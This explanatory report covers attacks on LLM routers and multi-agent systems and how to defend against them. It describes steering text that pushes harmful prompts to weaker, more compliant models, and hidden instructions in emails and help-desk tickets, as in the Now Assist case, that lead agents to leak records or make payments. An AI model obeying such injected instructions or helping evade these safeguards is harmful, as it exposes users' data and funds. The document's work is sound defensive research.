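The matrix factorisation router sent all the simple arithmetic questions to GPT-4o, although a much smaller model could have answered them. It sent 48 of the 50 harmful prompts to Mistral 7B, which complied with every harmful prompt. GPT-4o refused them all unless the researchers reworded them with an advanced jailbreak. With this router, the pair would have complied with 96% of the unmodified harmful prompts, compared with none for GPT-4o alone.

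The routers seem to respond to a request's category more than its difficulty. When the researchers added mathematical or programming keywords to requests about other subjects, the routing decision changed 98% of the time on average. A harmful request in plain English may look like an easy writing task. The router may also have learned the pattern from its training data, since 45 of the 48 prompts it sent to Mistral closely resembled training examples.

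The Bedrock figures are harder to interpret. The Anthropic router sent 90% of the harmful prompts to Claude 3 Haiku, but Kassem and colleagues do not report how often Haiku complied. The routing did no harm if Haiku refused as reliably as Sonnet.

### How far a user can steer the choice

A router chooses a model based on text that the user wrote, much as Microsoft's old directory interface took the victim's identity from the unsigned part of a token. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) measured how much such text can change the router's choice. They tested *control plane integrity*, their term for the property that users' requests cannot subvert the system's decisions about which models to use.

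Most of their experiments steered requests from the weak model to the strong one. An attacker might do this to run up a company's bill, or to get an expensive model's answers at a cheap service's price. The researchers used a program to find a short string that raised the router's score, then added that string to every request. When they had full access to the router, this moved 73% to 100% of the weak model's requests to the strong one. Strings optimised on one router also worked on others, though less reliably.

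The strings' effect varied widely across commercial routers. On Unify, they moved 79% to 91% of the weak model's requests to the strong model, and on NotDiamond 15% to 21%. On OpenRouter, some strings moved every request and others had no effect. Asking the router for the stronger model mostly failed. With the matrix factorisation router, it sent all the maths questions that would have gone to the strong model to the weak one.

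Steering requests up to the strong model costs money but doesn't usually weaken the safeguards. In an appendix, Shafran and colleagues steered requests down instead. They moved 67% to 78% of the strong model's requests to the weak model on the matrix factorisation router, but only 1% to 5% on the Llama-based one. They used ordinary questions, so the test did not show how downward steering affects safety.

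In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of steering text on 250 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks. The strong model, GPT-4o, gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts, and the weak one, Mixtral 8x7B, to 76%. The researchers set each router's threshold to send about half of the prompts to each model, then added the steering text. The table shows the share of prompts that got a harmful answer.

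| Router | No steering | Text optimised on the router's scores | Text written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
| Similar past questions | 45.2% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| BERT | 45.2% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| Llama-based | 40.4% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

The sum from the chatbot example closely predicts the matrix factorisation results. It gives 43.2% when half the prompts go to each model, and the measured rate was 42.8%. Steering raised Mixtral's share of the prompts to 96.2%. At that share the sum gives 73.5%, and the measured rate was 73.4%. The steering text therefore seems to have changed which model answered without making either model much more compliant.

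Routing raised the rate of harmful answers by 32.4 points, from 10.4% for GPT-4o alone to 42.8%, and the steering attack added another 30.6 points. But the researchers chose the even split, and a real router might send a larger or smaller share of harmful prompts to its weak model.

Soon after GPT-5's release, the security company Adversa AI claimed that simple phrases could make GPT-5's router send prompts to older models with weaker safeguards, according to SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability*. Adversa noticed that some old jailbreaks were working again and inferred that different models were answering. This inference is plausible, but ChatGPT did not show the router's decisions, and a single model can also answer inconsistently.

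### Filters and disclosure

A filter in front of the router can look for steering text. Shafran and colleagues tested one that measured how unnatural each request looked. In one test it caught 97% of steered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones, but it caught none after they optimised the steering text to look natural as well. Having a good language model check or rewrite every request would probably cost too much, since routers are meant to save money.

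Zhang and colleagues trained a filter on pairs of normal and steered requests. It caught over 99% of existing attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal requests on average. Attackers may adapt to this filter too. Even a perfect filter would not stop harmful requests that reach the weak model without steering, and these caused about half of the extra harm with the matrix factorisation router.

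Commercial routing services usually tell customers which model answered, so that they can check their bills. Attackers can use the same information to see whether their steering worked. In *Route to Rome Attack*, Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026) needed only 120 of these visible decisions, which cost them $0.98, to build an imitation of OpenRouter's router and tune their text on it. The text raised the share of requests going to the strong models from 27% to 74%. GPT-5's automatic mode doesn't reveal which model answered, so the researchers could only judge from the style and quality of the answers that the same text probably worked there. Hiding the choice makes an attack harder to tune, but it also keeps customers from noticing when a weaker model answers.

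### Sending sensitive conversations to a better protected model

A provider can also use a router to strengthen safeguards. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate.

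By 28 September, OpenAI was testing the system. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which the technology site The Decoder noted is broader than acute distress.

Tech Edition's *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025) reported complaints from paying subscribers that OpenAI was moving them to a more cautious model without their consent. The Decoder pointed out that the critics on Reddit were mostly experienced users, while OpenAI had designed the router for a broader public, most of whom never look at the model settings. OpenAI could have addressed part of the complaint by labelling each switched reply, but labels would also have helped people find wording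 that avoided the switch.

OpenAI also improved the model most people were already using. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that this work reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%, so a conversation the router misses should do less harm. In December, OpenAI stopped automatically sending complicated questions from free and Go users to its reasoning models, a change that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes to cost. A provider that relies on routing for safety would need to retest the routing after changes like this.

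It isn't clear how much a safety router adds over using one safe model for everything. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) chose the safest single model using the same data they used to train a router, then tested both on kinds of harmful request absent from that data. Compared with the single model, the router reduced harmful answers by 0.7 percentage points on average with two models available and by 3.1 points with 44. In most of the model pools they tested, the router sent every request to that single model. However, the safest of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model, so a company may not want to use it for everyone.

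A router that chooses a model only at the start also can't react to later events, such as an agent encountering a malicious instruction in a web page. On one benchmark of such attacks, Bhatti and Vaddina found that even a perfect router would reduce harm by at most two percentage points, partly because the models tested rarely failed. *RADE* (2026) recommends routing partly by how severe a failure would be, and being able to switch to a stronger model after the first one has answered. The stronger model may be unable to read the first one's reasoning blocks and so have to work without them.

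### Downgrade attacks on TLS

Web browsers once had a similar problem. A browser and a server could end up using an old protocol even when both supported a modern version of TLS. Some faulty servers dropped the connection when a browser proposed a version they didn't recognise, so browsers retried with an older one. An attacker on the network could interrupt the first attempts until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, from 1996, and then exploit that protocol's weaknesses. Google researchers showed this in 2014 with an attack named POODLE. Unlike DROWN, it required the browser itself to use the old protocol.

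TLS already had both sides confirm the messages of a completed negotiation, but this check did not cover earlier failed attempts. To fix this, browsers began to add a marker when they retried with an older version, and a server that supported a newer version would refuse the connection. TLS 1.3, from 2018, added a check for the browser to make. If a server that supports TLS 1.3 agrees to an older version, it puts a fixed pattern in the random number it sends. A browser that also supports TLS 1.3 ends the connection if it sees this pattern.

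For a router, the nearest equivalent would be a signed statement with each answer, naming the model and the request. The customer's software could then reject answers from models the customer hasn't approved. This would help if someone else planted steering text in a document, or if a reseller quietly substituted a cheaper model. The company running the model would have to sign the statement, because a dishonest reseller could sign a false one.

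Without such a statement, customers have to work out from the answers which model they are getting. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a statistical test to detect services that replace 10% of a model's answers with a substitute's. The test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that made no substitutions. But the test needs many answers, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work showing that a weaker model can be trained to evade tests of this kind.

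A signed statement would not stop jailbreaks, because a user who steers a harmful request to a weak model wants the downgrade. In a TLS downgrade attack, by contrast, both parties want the stronger protocol and the attacker sits between them. Only the provider can prevent these jailbreaks, for example by checking whether the chosen model's safeguards are strong enough for the request before releasing the answer. This check would have to be independent of the router's score, or the same steering text might defeat both.

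Adversa's chief executive, Alex Polyakov, suggests putting a guardrail in front of the router, making every model safe, or ideally both. Making every model safe is comparable to disabling SSL 3.0, as browsers eventually did. It is the more dependable fix, because the router's choice matters little if all the models rarely fail. But the extra safeguards could reduce the savings the router was meant to provide.

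## Agents that act on requests from less privileged agents

A router hands each request to a single model, but in many newer products one model, the *orchestrator*, splits a task among *sub-agents*, which may run on the same model or on different ones. The agents often have different permissions. For example, one may only be able to read documents, while another can make payments. If the payment agent does whatever the document agent asks, anyone who can influence the document agent can spend the company's money.

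### How a request gains authority

An agent reads the result of each action before it plans the next, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. The result is usually text, and so is the message one agent sends to give another a task.

Plain text doesn't record where each part came from. An orchestrator may read a user's request, a web page and an email, then write a sub-agent a short message based on all three. The sub-agent can't reliably tell which parts of the message the user asked for. It then calls a tool with a credential that often identifies only the sub-agent, not the user it is working for.

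*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, gives an example in which a user asks for a summary of some invoices and the system makes a payment. The paper lists the steps together and discusses the checks elsewhere, so the pairing of steps with checks in this table is approximate.

| Step | What happens | Missing check |
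|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox | Record what the user has allowed: reading this inbox, and nothing else |
| 2 | The orchestrator reads an email from an outsider | Label the text as untrusted, and keep the label on anything derived from it |
| 3 | The email includes a request to make a payment | Compare the request with what the user allowed, since an email may supply information but not give orders |
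| 4 | The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent and leaves out that the task was read-only | Send the read-only limit along with the request, and have the finance agent's own policy check it before the agent accepts |
| 5 | The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays | Compare the action, the amount and the recipient with the original task |
| 6 | The payment service confirms who is calling but cannot tell that an email prompted the payment | Require evidence that leads back to the user's request, and log it |

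The request gains most of its authority at step 4, when it changes from a sentence in a stranger's email to an instruction from the orchestrator, which the finance agent normally obeys. An orchestrator that can only read could not act on the request by itself. Authentication succeeds at step 5 because the credential is genuine. The first two checks would not stop the payment by themselves, but the later ones depend on them, because a payment tool can't compare a payment with the original task if nobody has recorded that task.

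### When the agent has a right that the user lacks

In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) define the confused deputy with a permission graph, which is essentially a list of who may access what. If R is the set of permitted pairs, then (user, calendar) ∈ R means that the user may access the calendar. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target for a user and both of these are true:

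(user, target) ∉ R

(agent, target) ∈ R

Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the assistant does, because it also handles administrative work. If the assistant provides the salaries, it has used its own permissions when it should have used the employee's.

This describes Hardy's compiler well, but it doesn't quite fit the invoices. The user who asked for a summary may be entitled to make payments, which would make the first line false. The sender of the email is the one without that right. Siu and colleagues classify this case as indirect prompt injection, because the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the payment doesn't serve the user's task. Surapani and colleagues regard such injection as a kind of confused deputy. Their view is more useful for designing a repair, because it raises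 the question of what the agent was able to do, as well as whether someone deceived it.

One definition could cover both cases if "user" meant whoever's words led to the action, but the system would then have to work out whose words those were. Siu and colleagues call this instruction attribution and consider it an open problem, since it requires tracing a model's output back to the input that caused it. They limit their framework to one agent working for one user, and leave open how permissions should pass from one agent to another.

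### Now Assist

ServiceNow's Now Assist had this problem in 2025. The product adds AI agents to the software that ServiceNow sells to companies for running help desks and other internal services. ServiceNow (2026) began renaming it ServiceNow Otto in July. Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at the security company AppOmni, found that someone with few permissions could get one of these agents to enlist a more powerful one.

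Three default settings made this possible:

- The language model supported *agent discovery*, which lets an agent that can't finish a task find another that can. Both of the models on offer supported it.
- Now Assist put all the agents on the same chat channel into one team, often without the customer realising.
- It marked each agent as discoverable when the customer published it.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator. One read and summarised help-desk tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He created an ordinary user who could write tickets but could not read other people's. As that user, he hid an instruction in a ticket's description. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, it enlisted the second, which read a confidential ticket and copied its contents into the ordinary user's ticket. ServiceNow's protection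 against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an ordinary user the administrator's role and to email records to an outside address.

The agents ran with the permissions of whoever started them, which in the ticket test was the administrator. The summarising agent therefore had the right to read the confidential ticket and lacked only the tool to do so. Costello had restricted the agents to administrators, so they always ran with an administrator's rights. ServiceNow's access lists could not have prevented this. According to ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*, they control who may start an agent, not what it does once it is running.

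ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly (The Hacker News, 2025). Anthropic responded similarly to Green's replays. ServiceNow's answer is correct in the narrow sense that the administrator could have taken each action. But an ordinary user read a ticket that the access rules were supposed to keep from him, and customers who kept the default settings were exposed to this.

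AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding. On 19 November 2025, it announced a product that monitors Now Assist agents for this kind of attack (AppOmni, 2025). The tests took place in Costello's own set-up, and the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents, lists them as risk research, not as an incident.

Some of the changes AppOmni recommends are free. Customers can put powerful tools in supervised mode, which requires a person to approve each action. The attack works only if the tools run without approval. Customers can also split the agents into separate teams, so that an agent that reads tickets from strangers can't find one that changes records.

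ServiceNow also offers *role masking*, which narrows an agent's permissions. By default, an agent inherits the permissions of the person who starts it, according to a post on the company's site by Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee. With a mask, the agent keeps only the roles that are also on an approved list. ServiceNow's *Role masking in Now Assist AI agents* describes masks that apply to the workflow, the agent and the tool, in that order. If an administrator has roles A, B and C, the workflow's list contains A and B, and the agent's list contains B and C, the agent runs with only B. Masks could stop a ticket agent from handing out administrator roles, but they might not have stopped it from copying one ticket into another, because the same role can cover both tickets. Masks also don't apply to agents that run under their own identity, which ServiceNow calls an AI user.

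### What common agent frameworks check

Many companies build agents with a *framework*, a library of code that connects a model to its tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026), an independent researcher, examined three such projects: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents handle payments. He read specific versions of their public source code to find out what happens between a model requesting an action and a tool carrying it out.

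LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks whether a particular use of a tool is allowed. In LangChain and LlamaIndex, the code looks up the tool by name and runs it with whatever values the model supplied. It may check that an account number is in the right format, but not whether the company does business with that account. Stripe's toolkit can restrict an agent to certain kinds of action and relies on a payment key with limited powers. Within those limits, it forwards the amount and the customer that the model chose.

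Mellafe Zuvic confirmed this by running LangChain with a simulated payment system. He supplied a fixed model output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain carried it out. A companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result. He then put his own checking program, ScopeGate, between the model and the tools. It refused the same request because the new account was not on a list the operator had approved.

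ScopeGate refuses anything it has no rule for. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 attempts by a model that read the reason for each refusal and tried again. It allowed all ten legitimate requests, but ten is too few to show that it would rarely block legitimate ones. Such checks are easy to get wrong. In an earlier version, a payment could get past the limit on size if its amount was "not a number", a special value in many programming languages. The check refused only amounts greater than the limit, and "not a number" never counts as greater than anything.

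The frameworks' makers leave these checks to the developer, much as Microsoft's library did with its email team. They do not claim to have built an authorisation system.

*Delegation Without Trust* by Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a partly different set of frameworks. They tested LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three had any built-in limit on what a hijacked agent could do with its tools. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, did somewhat better because it ties each access token to one server, but it cannot narrow an agent's authority when that agent passes work to another. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product to fill this gap, but Mellafe Zuvic's audit supports their finding on LangGraph.

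### Signed approvals in a team of four agents

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a repair on a complete team of agents in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. A Supervisor, which is ordinary code with no language model, passes each task along a fixed route. A Researcher gathers information, a Validator decides whether to approve the action, and an Executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email records. The researchers wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe.

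In the protected version, the Executor does not rely on the Validator's word. It makes two checks:

1. The approval must come with a signed token that names the task and what the action may touch. The token contains a number that works only once, so nobody can use an old approval again.
2. A separate program, the policy oracle, must find that the rules permit the action. It never reads the documents or the agents' messages, so text hidden in them can't influence it.

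The team faced two attacks. The first attack replaced the Validator with a routine that held the key for signing tokens and approved everything. In the second, the Researcher retrieved a document containing the false statement that the action had already been approved. The table gives averages over three runs with different random seeds. The Observer in the last row is an extra model call that removes false approvals before the Validator reads them.

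| Attack | Protection | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised Validator | None | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised Validator | Token and policy | 0% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | None | 0% | 59.3% |
| False approval in a document | Token and policy | 0% | 49.1% |
| False approval in a document | Token, policy and Observer | 0% | 7.4% |

The first two rows show that the Executor can be safe even when the agent instructing it is completely compromised. They don't show how often an attacker could compromise a real Validator, because the researchers replaced the Validator themselves.

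The false approval never led to an unsafe action, even without protection, so the token and policy had no unsafe action to block. The document was so obviously suspicious that the Validator rejected about half of the safe tasks along with the unsafe ones. Adding the Observer prevented most of the rejections of safe tasks, but the Validator then approved about one unsafe task in 24, which the Executor's checks blocked. A subtler document might have deceived the Validator more often.

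Safin and colleagues repeated the first attack with each check alone. The policy alone worked as well as both together, while the token alone worked no better than no protection. They conclude that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". They ran this comparison with only one seed, but that matters less because the compromised Validator used no language model and its behaviour didn't vary. The bigger limitation is that the attacker held the signing key, as Storm-0558 did at Microsoft, and could sign anything. The researchers did not test an attacker without the key, against whom the token should be useful.

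The policy's perfect score in the main tests shows only that the Executor followed its rules, because the researchers built those rules from the same labels they used to mark the results. When they wrote a separate set of rules without using the labels, it also let no unsafe task through. But the same group wrote the tasks and both sets of rules, and the tasks involved only 13 kinds of action. A company with thousands of kinds of action would find it harder to write rules that are neither too loose nor too strict.

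### Cheaper models as readers of untrusted text

Reading large numbers of emails and web pages is routine work, so a company has reason to give it to a cheap model. If cheap models are easier to mislead, the most dangerous text will go to the agent most likely to be misled by it.

There is some evidence that cheaper models are more likely to follow hidden instructions. Mellafe Zuvic cites his own companion test of 27 models, in which hidden instructions asked for an unauthorised action and presented it as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action an average of 60.3% of the time, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Individual models ranged from 100% for GPT-4o mini to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. He gives no margin of error for the two averages. He counted attempts rather than successful attacks because the test environment blocked the actions.

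In that test, each model worked alone and had a single exchange. Safin and colleagues used a team, but all its model-driven agents ran on Google's Gemma 4 31B. So only the first study varied the strength of the model that read the untrusted text, and it did not do so within a team.

No one has measured how a weak reader affects a stronger agent that acts on its requests. The stronger agent might recognise a strange request and refuse it. It might also be less likely to refuse a request from another agent than the same request in an email, particularly if the reader has rewritten it as a neat summary. An experiment could measure the effect by keeping the acting agent the same and changing only the model that reads for it. Until then, a company can't assume that a strong acting agent makes up for a weak reader.

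### Authority that shrinks at each step

The proposed repairs mostly avoid the question of who influenced whom. They assume that an attacker may control any of the agents, and limit what each agent can do. The user's permission travels with the request, and each agent can pass on the same authority or less, but never more:

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂

A₀ is the set of actions that the user has allowed for this task, A₁ is the part of A₀ given to the orchestrator, and A₂ is the part given to the sub-agent. A program outside the models allows the sub-agent to take an action only if that action is in A₂. If A₀ contains only actions that the user has the right to take, the employee in the salary example can't get the database through an assistant, however many agents the request passes through.

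Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The permission covers a flight to that city on that day for up to $1,500. A booking sub-agent finds a fare of $847, and a checkpoint compares the amount, the destination and the card's owner with the permission before the payment goes through. If a malicious listing led the agent to send $847 to somebody else, the checkpoint would block the payment. But it would probably allow a needlessly expensive ticket at $1,490. Narrowing an agent's authority limits the damage it can do if misled, but leaves some room for misuse within those limits.

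The checkpoint can block an attack without recognising it. In another of their examples, a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a hidden request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The permission covers only reading the calendar, so the checkpoint blocks both the salary lookup and the email. It would also block them if the agent had attempted them by mistake. The user can then review the refusal and approve the action once if it was legitimate.

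A checkpoint's location affects what it can catch. A checkpoint beside the email service has access to the valid credential and the outside address, but not the invitation that prompted the message, so it must either block all outside email or let this message through. A checkpoint beside the orchestrator can identify where the request came from, but a sub-agent that contacts the email service directly will bypass it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both places.

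Dantuluri and Sundi built a small version of such a system and measured how much a compromised sub-agent could reach. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a sub-agent with an ordinary shared credential could perform all 8,100. When authority shrank at each step, the sub-agent could perform only the task it had received, which averaged 1.5 actions. Both results follow from how the scenarios were set up, so they illustrate the principle but are not evidence from a working company. The timing is more informative, because each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to reply. The system failed when an attacker could impersonate a token's owner, so it still depends on sound authentication.

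### What the repair costs

The main drawback of permissions that shrink is that they make agents less flexible. People use agents because they don't want to plan every step, but a shrinking permission has to start from a list of what the task may involve. Someone who writes "sort out these tickets" has not said which records the agent may change, and may not know.

A language model could turn the request into a list of permissions. Surapani and colleagues describe a system, PAuth, that derives them from the wording of a task, but warn that the wording can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may lead to excessive permissions. Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly, because an attacker who can mislead the model could then rewrite the rules. His position is safer and suits payments, where a company can keep a list of approved accounts,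 but it is much less practical for open-ended work. A reasonable compromise might be to let a model draft the permissions before it has read any outside content, and have the user confirm them.

Restricting agents also makes some useful combinations of work awkward. Surapani and colleagues recommend that an agent lose its permission to change anything after reading untrusted text, until someone renews that permission. An email assistant reads messages from strangers and then sends replies, so it would constantly have to stop and ask. Separating Now Assist agents into teams has a similar drawback. Agent discovery was meant to let an agent find help that nobody had thought to give it, and separate teams prevent that.

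People who see too many approval requests start to approve them without reading, or choose an option to allow everything in future. Surapani and colleagues suggest matching the check to the risk. An agent could read ordinary documents with only a log entry, but would need the user's approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The approval screen should show the exact action, the recipient and the text that prompted it, because a user who sees only "Allow this?" is as poorly informed as the finance agent was.

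Trying to detect malicious text instead of restricting permissions can interfere even more with an agent's ordinary tasks. Siu and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack, in which a detector reduced successful attacks by 86% but cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. A filter that removed tools irrelevant to the task reduced attacks by 88%.

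A company can do most of the repair among its own agents by making them all use the same permissions and checkpoints. The repair is harder when one company's agent gives work to another company's agent. The companies may have no common way to describe a permission, and the second company can't verify that the first one narrowed it. Reid and colleagues expect such exchanges to become common as businesses, their customers and their suppliers all adopt agents.

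Reducing an agent's authority also does little about actions that are harmless individually but can be harmful together. An assistant with permission to read a calendar, contacts and some email may work out a relationship that none of them reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues found no existing mechanism that prevents an agent from combining sources to infer more than the original task required.
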